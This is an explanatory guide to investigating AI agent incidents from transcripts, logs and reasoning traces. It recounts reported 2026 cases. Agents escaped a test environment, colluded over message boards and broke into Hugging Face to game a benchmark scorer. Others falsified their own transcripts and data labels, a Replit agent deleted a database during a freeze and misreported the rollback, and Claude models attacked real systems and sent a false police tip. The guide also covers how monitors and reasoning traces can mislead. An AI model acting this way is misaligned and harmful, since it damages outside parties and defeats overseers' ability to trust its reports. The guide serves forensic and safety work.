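| The database deleted 48 customer records | Confirmed | Confirmed, if the hosting company supplies the log and backup |
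| The agent requested 45 of the deletions | Confirmed | Supported, since only the retailer's transcript links them to the agent |
| The model requested the other three | Confirmed | Open |
| The last of those three came before the employee's message | Supported | Supported |
| Somebody removed three entries from the transcript | Open | Open, and nothing shows that any are missing |
| The agent misunderstood "duplicate" | Supported | Supported |

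The evidence supports the order of the deletion and the message but doesn't prove it, because the message has no outside timestamp and the investigator has to assume the clock behaved normally between the nearest anchors. The finding about "duplicate" is an inference from the nine deletions of people who shared an address, and even a full reasoning trace might not confirm it.

The examiner should give the evidence for each label and say what could change it. For the three deletions in the second version of the case, the report could read: "The database ran three further deletions through the shared login. The examiner found no entry for them in the agent's transcript. The available records do not show whether the agent or an employee made them, but logs from the employees' software might."

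## Testing whether the record is complete and true

The labels "confirmed", "supported" and "open" are only as reliable as the logs behind them. In the retailer's case, the investigator assumed that nobody had invented entries in the transcript and that the database had logged every deletion. Several checks can test assumptions like these, though a failed check often has an innocent explanation.

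| Check | What a pass suggests | Innocent reasons for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry's parent is in the file | Nothing is missing from the middle of the file | The harness summarised the conversation |
| Tool calls match across sources | Two programs recorded the same requests | One source has expired or covers another session |
| Every outside effect has a tool call | The transcript accounts for the visible harm | A script or a person caused the effect |
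| The copy's hash still matches | Nobody has changed the copy since collection | Somebody opened and saved the working copy |
| The agent had no write access to its logs | The agent did not edit them | The agent had access but never used it |
| The reasoning fits the actions | The stated reason is possible | The provider's summary left something out |
| Repeated runs produce the same action | The model is prone to act this way | The model, its context or an outside service has changed |

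### Looking for missing entries

A broken parent link can reveal a missing entry in the middle of a transcript, but not a missing end. If somebody deletes the last 20 lines, no remaining entry refers to them, and the file looks like a session that finished early. OpenClaw's runtime logs, if they survive, can help because, according to Gruber and Hilgert, the logs mark the start and end of each run and tool call. If the logs show that a run ended at 15:20 but its transcript stops at 14:50, the transcript is probably incomplete.

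OpenClaw also saves a stop reason and token counts with each of the model's replies. If the stop reason is `toolUse` but the reply contains no tool call, something is missing. The token counts can reveal larger gaps, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Suppose the input grows by 12,000 tokens between two replies, but the entries between them contain only about 2,000 tokens of text. The other 10,000 may come from entries that somebody removed, or from a memory file that the harness added without saving a copy. The mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove tampering.

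An investigator can also start from the effects, listing every email sent, file changed and order placed during the run, then looking for the tool call behind each one. One call can start a script that changes thousands of files, so an effect without its own call does not necessarily mean the record has a gap. A call without an effect also needs explaining. If the transcript shows a sent email but the mail server has no trace of it, the message may have failed without an error, or somebody may have added the transcript entry later.

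Reading a file usually doesn't leave the effects that changing one does, so a report can make much firmer claims about what else the agent changed than about what else it read.

A complete transcript can still mislead an investigator who overlooks what the harness dropped from the model's input. The OpenClaw agent kept deleting its owner's email even though the owner had told it not to act. The usual explanation is that the harness summarised a long conversation and lost that instruction. AI Investigations points out that this is the owner's reconstruction, which nobody else has examined. OpenClaw marks each point where it summarises a conversation, so an examiner with the transcript could check whether the instruction was in the summary.

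### Whether anyone could have altered the log

A matching hash covers only the time since collection. To protect a log from the start, an operator can chain the hashes as the harness writes each entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. Changing entry 40 changes its hash and every later one. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate the chain, so the operator has to store some of the hashes somewhere else. A copy of the latest hash also makes it possible to detect entries missing from the end, because a shortened file will no longer produce that hash.

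Append-only storage accepts new entries and blocks changes to old ones, including deletion, for a set time. It protects entries after they arrive, but it can't prevent the harness from writing a false entry or leaving one out.

An agent that can run shell commands may be able to change its own transcript, just as a person might. Andrea Fortuna's *When the AI lies to its own logs* calls a log that an agent can write to an "untrusted witness". OpenClaw's commands run on the machine that holds its transcripts, but the operator can confine them to a container, an isolated environment with few permissions. If the settings from the time of the incident show no container, the agent probably had the access it needed to change its transcript.

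Next, the investigator searches the tool calls for references to the transcript's folder. A direct edit should leave some trace, because the harness adds a command's result to the transcript after the command has run. A script that edits the transcript after the session ends would not leave that trace. On a test installation with the same settings, the investigator can ask the agent to add a harmless line to its own transcript. If it succeeds, the original agent could have done the same, but the test doesn't show that it did.

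In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) writes that current systems seem relatively bad at hiding what they do, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in traces and logs. But agents have started trying to hide their actions, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents at OpenAI that researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. Rein recommends treating a transcript as untrusted input. That matters if the investigator asks an AI model to summarise the transcript, because the model may treat text in it as an instruction.

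### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the model's answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may reach an answer first and then write a justification for it. Writing the trace may help the model compute the answer without describing that computation. Or the wording may carry a hidden meaning. Different tests detect different failures, and the leading developers have not published results from a full set of tests.

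Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for invented justifications by asking models pairs of questions with opposite answers. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then asked the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs. In the published example, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 runs, this time arguing that it made little sense to compare places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these arguments might find it persuasive.

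The full experiment covered 15 models and 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5% on that type of question.
- The question it answered worse was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

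GPT-4o-mini met all three on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs.

An investigator should not treat 0.04% as the chance that a trace is misleading. The method catches only contradictions that recur over many runs, on simple questions of fact. Arcuschin and colleagues also accept that changing the order of a question might change which facts a model recalls, although they found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began. An investigator also usually has only one trace of one action and no opposite case to compare it with.

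Other experiments plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it when the hint changes the answer. This is closer to an investigator's problem, since a prompt injection is also text that may have influenced the model. But the results depend heavily on the grading method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method rated 69.7% of traces faithful and another rated 82.6%. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

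Traces from some newer models may be weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra writes shorter traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes almost nothing. One test appears to have added a patient's opinion to health questions. The addition shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave an "independent-looking rationale". Astra mentioned the influence in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so investigators should read the answer as well as the trace. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring, while the older model more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides meaning in unrelated text.

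The decline is uneven. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still finds the model's reasoning legible. They also report that unfaithful reasoning is becoming less common in Anthropic's own tests of its more powerful models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more worried, and warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

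A trace with no mention of an influence is therefore poor evidence that the influence was absent, but what does appear in a trace can be much more useful. AISI tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks in which the model often asked the user for permission to take certain actions. Sometimes it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and in some of those runs the model identified the replies as automated in its raw reasoning. Such a trace is strong evidence that the model did not mistake an automated reply for a person's approval.

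A trace can also expose a gap in the rest of the record. If it contains a price that appears only in a file the agent supposedly never opened, the investigator has good reason to look for a missing tool call.

A convincing trace may still be factually wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B to find security flaws in code. The model wrote that certain characters in the input would make the program write past the end of its memory. Three AI judges, who could see the code and the reference answer, all accepted this claim. A human expert rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same character. Across three models, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A specialist should therefore check any technical claims in a trace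 that matter to the case.

### Running the agent again

Engineers can stage a crash to test whether a car's event data recorder is accurate. It seems natural to test an agent's log in the same way, by giving the agent the same request and comparing the results. But an agent may not act the same way twice. Gruber and Hilgert identify three sources of variation:

- **Sampling.** The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different tools.
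- **Context.** The harness builds the input from memory and workspace files, which can differ slightly from one run to the next.
- **Outside services.** A website or mail server may return something different the second time.

In the paper's reminder example, the same request could make the agent either schedule a job or edit `HEARTBEAT.md`. If a suspect's computer contains the scheduled job but the investigator's rerun produces the edit, the difference doesn't refute the original log.

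Some differences do suggest that a log is incomplete or altered. The settings files, credential stores and folder layout stayed the same across Gruber and Hilgert's runs because ordinary program code creates them. Ordinary code also writes the header at the start of every OpenClaw transcript, which records the session's identifier, time and working directory. If a disputed transcript has no header and every test transcript from the same version has one, the model's randomness can't explain the missing header.

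An investigator who controls the model can sometimes reproduce its output exactly. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-14B twice on the same tasks and got identical text every time. Their model only analysed a piece of code, without a changing memory or outside services. In a setup like that, a mismatch between the rerun and the log would be a serious reason to question the log.

For most agents, a rerun is useful for measuring how often the agent repeats an action. As AI Investigations puts it, "findings are rates, not facts". The investigator can start from the entry just before the harmful action, feed the model the recorded messages and tool results, and count how often it takes the same action. Using recorded tool results removes variation from outside services and prevents the test from causing new harm.

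Changing one part of an agent's input can show whether that part affects its behavior. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. A similar result after a real incident would be evidence that vague instructions had made the harm more likely, but it could not show that they caused that particular action.

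Rare behaviour needs many runs. If a model does something in a share *p* of runs, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Somebody who repeated that task 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no false labels. Even a model that misbehaves in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of producing 20 clean runs in a row. A few clean reruns by an operator are therefore very weak evidence that an agent doesn't misbehave.

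The model may also behave differently if it recognises the rerun as a test. In about half of the samples from Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included statements that it might be under evaluation. Investigators should therefore make the copy as realistic as they safely can, and report the rate with the model version, the settings and every known difference from the original run.

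### The agent's own explanation

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), it then told him that a rollback would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback "impossible in this case" and had said that all versions of the database were gone. He then found that the rollback worked.

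Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The published evidence doesn't settle which, but he could test the answer without knowing why it was wrong. The backups were a better source than the agent, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said they allowed a "one-click restore", according to The Stack. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed, or reported a permanent loss that never happened.

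The agent also offered explanations that nobody could test. Tom's Hardware reports that it said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, rated the damage 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. These apparent confessions are text the model generated in response to an angry customer's questions, not measurements of the damage or observations of what happened inside the model.

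NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". As of June 2026, AI Investigations had found no published investigation, so the public account rests largely on Lemkin's posts, the agent's statements and Masad's response. The agent had also fabricated records, so the data it left behind needs checking against an earlier backup.

Newer models can also stick to a false account. When Apollo questioned Astra after it had falsified labels, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or did not correct them. A model's account may therefore stay consistent under repeated questioning and still be false.

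AI Investigations recommends treating an agent's statements as "artifacts, not testimony". After safely copying the original session, an investigator can question the agent in a separate copy, using neutral wording and asking each question several times. The answers are useful if they contain something to check. For example, if the agent says "I deleted the folder because the disk was full", the investigator can check the system's record of free space. A statement like "I panicked" can't be checked against a record, so it belongs in the report only as a quotation.

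## What investigations of provider-held transcripts have shown

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own transcripts after agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI also let outside researchers read more than a thousand transcripts that included the model's full reasoning. These cases are the best public evidence of what investigators can do with records that customers and victims rarely see.

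Nearly all the agents were running in the companies' own tests and lacked some of the safeguards that customers' agents have, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. The records also lasted longer than a customer's might. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that the company generally stores the records of benchmark tests.

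### Hugging Face's reconstruction

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not yet know which model was behind it. The company used AI agents to turn a log of more than 17,000 events into a timeline in hours instead of days.

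Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the real attack commands it had to submit. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident, which is good advice for anyone who may have to analyse an agent's malicious commands.

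A fuller account followed on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on 11 July.

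Much of this reconstruction depended on luck. The agents had set up a base on a rented machine that belonged to neither company, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while shutting the intrusion down. It then matched those logs to its own platform's records. Without the retrieved logs, it would have had only the traces the agents left on its own systems. The total of 17,600 counts only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

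The details of each action mattered as much as the count. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, noticed that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command with a setting that only simulates the result. An investigator who counted those commands without reading their settings would have wrongly reported attempts to destroy data.

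Hugging Face's explanation of why the agents acted was less well supported. It inferred that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, but METR, which later read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of them already believed their tasks were impossible. Hugging Face's summary also refers to "the agent", while METR counted about 700 that took part.

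### How the two companies made the connection

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.

Two days later, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's security staff to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI reports that the staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

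These shared identifiers served the same purpose as the customer numbers in the retailer's case. Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems but not whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had caused this harm. The account name, the server name and the credentials appeared in both companies' records, so the companies could match the records without comparing timestamps.

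OpenAI could have started investigating much earlier, because it had seen warning signs and presumably already held transcripts that would have explained them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents in separate tests were leaving notes for one another. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the system that hosted the board. OpenAI says that even then, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognise the significance of the messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company "missed and failed to act on".

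Investigators may also have lost evidence in the clean-up in early July. OpenAI says it took the compromised system offline and preserved its storage. According to METR, OpenAI said that switching to a fresh system erased all the earlier messages. It is unclear from the two accounts whether the preserved storage still contains those messages. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

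On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of its agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 in free API credits. The team's 91-page analysis appeared on the same day in August as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

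The two sides agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they had cooperated or concealed anything. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

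OpenAI also set the period METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's agents had used message boards since May, and they broke further into the company's own systems after 13 July. METR could therefore describe the attack in detail but could not investigate whether it was part of a longer pattern.

Within those limits, the researchers had unusually good access. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the full reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. METR also could not rerun the agents, because OpenAI had taken the sensible precaution of shutting down and encrypting the main model involved.

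### Finding out what was missing

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more. METR wanted to know how much of the attack these covered. The message board was a separate record of the same agents, so the researchers could check by picking messages from it at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. A message with no matching transcript meant that all or part of a transcript was missing.

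During the second visit, METR picked 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It found the writers of three of those 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six, and it estimated from a larger test that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the attack-related activity. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which missed most of the relevant activity.

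METR had asked for broader data before that visit. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because collecting everything would have taken much longer, and METR agreed as long as its report described the gap. But after reading the next draft, OpenAI gathered 1,196 transcripts with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. METR repeated its test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable writer of six more.

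| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
| Transcripts | About 80, then about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Entries from the message board | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Estimated coverage | Unknown | About 30% of activity in the attack | Just over 90% of activity on the board |

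There are far more entries than messages because the agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

Even the final set of transcripts had gaps. Three messages appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after the writer's transcript ended, so those transcripts probably stop too early. Two more messages remained on the board after a reset of the sending agent's environment erased that period from both its memory and its transcript. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were all small, obvious tests.

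Other investigators could use random samples in the same way when they trace outside effects back to tool calls. If they can trace only a third of a sample of emails or orders, the provider has probably left something out, whether or not it meant to.

### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not recover all the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The order of entries usually established the sequence of actions within one transcript, but METR needed timestamps to determine which of several hundred agents had made a discovery first.

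The researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example because it had run a command that prints the date or received a web page with a fresh timestamp. These are a kind of time anchor, like the matched deletions in the retailer's case. For an action between two anchors, METR estimated the time as

t = t₁ + (k / n) · (t₂ − t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are the times of the two anchors, n is the number of transcript steps from the first anchor to the second, and k is the number of steps from the first anchor to the action.

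Suppose an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again 20 steps later, at 14:10. The formula would place an action at the fifth step at 14:02:30. It treats every step as equally long, so it can be badly wrong. If the fourth step was a command that took eight minutes, the action happened after 14:08.

METR tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding one known time, estimating it from the others and comparing the two. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time. But the known times tended to cluster, so most of the tests were easy. Where known times were sparse, the method could fail badly, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

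METR then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times for the ten anchors were correct to within a few seconds, and its estimates for the ten actions between anchors were correct to within a few minutes.

This is good enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack over the course of a morning, but not which of two agents acted first if they were ten seconds apart. OpenAI's reply also shows that the company could look up exact times for a few actions. An investigator of a single harmful act should therefore ask the provider for the times of that act and the steps around it, even if the provider says it cannot supply times for the whole transcript.

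### What the full reasoning added

The agents' actions show that they attacked Hugging Face, and they recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task. According to METR, they joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

The reasoning also explains why agents kept working for days after they had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark required. They had done this within hours of setting up the board, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers straight away. An investigator who saw only their actions might have concluded that they were after more than a passing score.

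An agent's reasoning can also include options it considered but did not take. METR searched for agents that had thought about warning a human and found between three and six, all of which considered it briefly and did nothing. An action log would not distinguish these agents from the hundreds that apparently never considered it.

The earlier doubts about reasoning traces still apply, but METR compared hundreds of traces from agents in similar situations and kept finding the same reasons. This makes its explanation stronger than one based on a single trace, although the traces could all be misleading in the same way.

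### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three researchers could not read them in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. Safety filters interfered with the work at first, as they had for Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave the researchers versions of the model with fewer restrictions. A victim investigating from outside would be unlikely to get these versions.

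The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

More subtly, the AI reader tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change an innocent-looking description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved the behaviour.

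This was more worrying because the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that model had cooperated with the attackers. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running it. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

METR believes that a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Its experience suggests using AI to find passages and people to interpret the important ones. An investigator could also give the same passages to a model from another company, which would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

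### What METR could publish

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked where it had done so. Readers cannot check these paraphrases against the originals. METR also marked some words it was unsure how to interpret.

OpenAI could also remove any other information that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It removed details of how the main model was trained and used, and part of the method for estimating times. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

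METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions but that it stands by its conclusions. The admission is a reason for caution, particularly about the report's tone. METR still criticizes its own evidence, and it describes the missing transcripts in enough detail for others to judge how far to trust the report. A court or regulator that can compel a provider to produce records would not have to accept the same terms.

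### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a misconfiguration gave Claude internet access during a security exercise that should have had none, and Claude broke into the systems of a real organisation.

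The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations before it published its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. So nobody outside Anthropic was likely to report the harm or ask the company to preserve the records. Anthropic found the incidents because it had kept the transcripts and another company's incident prompted it to read them.

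In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of internet-connected runs that its AI search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which was older than the other three. Preparing for an outside review had therefore proved useful before METR read any of these transcripts.

Anthropic then searched far more widely:

| Search | Transcripts | Method | Result |
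|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 141,006 | AI agents looked for signs of unauthorised access | Three incidents in six runs |
| August 2026 | The set missed in July | A further scan | One more incident |
| Wider search, reported in September 2026 | About 481 million | A filter for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude | The same four incidents |

The first stage of the wider search looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. Anthropic reports that the search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

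Finding the four known cases again is a useful test, but a small one, and Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The search is also difficult because the incidents were so rare, involving seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had more than 9,000 false alarms to check. Making the search stricter would reduce false alarms but increase the risk of missing a real case. Claude also reviewed only the transcripts that the first stage passed on, so it could not catch any case that stage missed.

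Anyone reading a report that a search found nothing should therefore ask what the search could have found. Dubach similarly writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that data may have left even if the logs that investigators reviewed show no large transfer.

A search like this can find harm only after it has happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since added to its tests. The classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

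### Testing what Claude had said it believed

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to what Claude believed. The instructions had said there was no internet access, and Claude's reasoning often described the systems it attacked as part of a simulation. The company had relied too heavily on Claude's own words, and in September it partly withdrew this explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

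The change came from experiments that only someone with access to the model could run. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made a simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but its behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour more.

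Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. The original model had the same evidence but seems to have interpreted it in whatever way allowed it to continue. Studies of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that it was less sure than it sounded.

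In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic's July report treated as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the runs. An investigator with only the original transcript would have given the model too much credit.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads transcripts, including the model's reasoning, after a run. The monitor concluded that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring, so it would have missed the incident. It did catch the other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. METR's AI readers similarly accepted an agent's view of its own conduct. One possible remedy is to have the AI reader judge the tool calls and results before it sees the reasoning.

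Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so others can check its analysis in a way they can't with the OpenAI case. It has also agreed to an investigation by METR on wider terms than OpenAI's. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers were getting the same access to internal systems as employees. This should let them look for missing transcripts themselves instead of waiting for the company to supply them.

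### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, five days before Anthropic began its first search, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The site marked the tip as spam.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic described the case that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers several actions that Claude had taken on real websites. It also suspended live internet access for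 its internal evaluations.

The summer's searches had concentrated on break-ins. A search for stolen passwords or unexpected internet access might miss a false tip, because filling in a public form looks like ordinary browsing. To recognise the harm, a reader has to notice that the website belongs to the police, that the form concerns a real murder and that the model made up the information.

The police were also in a poor position to discover what had happened, because the tip they had was marked as spam and they had no obvious reason to connect it with an AI company.

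## Where the comparison with cars fails

The Philadelphia police had only a tip, which their website had marked as spam. Police at a crash have the car itself, and almost every new car contains an event data recorder. Regulators specify what this recorder must save, how accurately, and how others can read it. The method for investigating connected cars works fairly well for AI agents, but no general law requires an agent's provider or operator to keep a record that could explain an accident.

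### What a crash recorder must save

While a car is in use, its recorder keeps writing readings to temporary memory and overwriting the oldest ones. A crash triggers it to copy the latest readings to permanent memory. In the US, a regulation called Part 563 sets the requirements, and *Event Data Recorders* (2026) is the latest amendment to it by NHTSA, the road safety regulator. The EU applies *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), a set of technical rules from UNECE, a UN commission.

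| | US, current minimum | US, phased in from 2028 to 2031 | EU, under UN Regulation 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
| Speed, accelerator and brake before the crash | 5 seconds, 2 readings a second | 20 seconds, 10 readings a second | 5 seconds, 2 readings a second |
| Steering | Only if the recorder already saves it | Only if the recorder already saves it | Compulsory |
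| Status of systems such as adaptive cruise control | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
| Date, time and location | Optional | Optional | Outside the rules |

The EU requirements apply only where the car has a suitable sensor. UNECE's draft *UN R160* (August 2026) would change the recording intervals and sampling rates.

A recorder that takes only two readings a second can miss a brief press of the wrong pedal. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres between those readings, compared with 1.4 metres at ten readings a second. NHTSA also found that five seconds of recording was often too short for crashes at junctions, where the decisive mistake may come earlier. Manufacturers must fit the improved recorders to 25% of their recorder-equipped cars from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, though small manufacturers have longer.

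US manufacturers are allowed to leave the recorder out. A road safety group told NHTSA that more than 99% of vehicles have one, but the car industry warned that some manufacturers might disable recorders if they had to meet the original 2027 deadline. That risk was one of NHTSA's reasons for delaying the deadline.

Under Regulation 160, a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds triggers the recorder. The recorder must have room for at least three events, and the driver must not be able to switch it off. If an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the data so that a later event can't overwrite them.

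*49 C.F.R. § 563.10*, a US federal regulation, requires the mandatory readings to survive a standard crash test and stay readable for at least ten days. Regulation 160 also sets tolerances, such as 1 km/h for speed. The US test leaves out the accelerator and brake readings, probably because nobody is working the pedals in a test car, but those may be the readings that people dispute in court.

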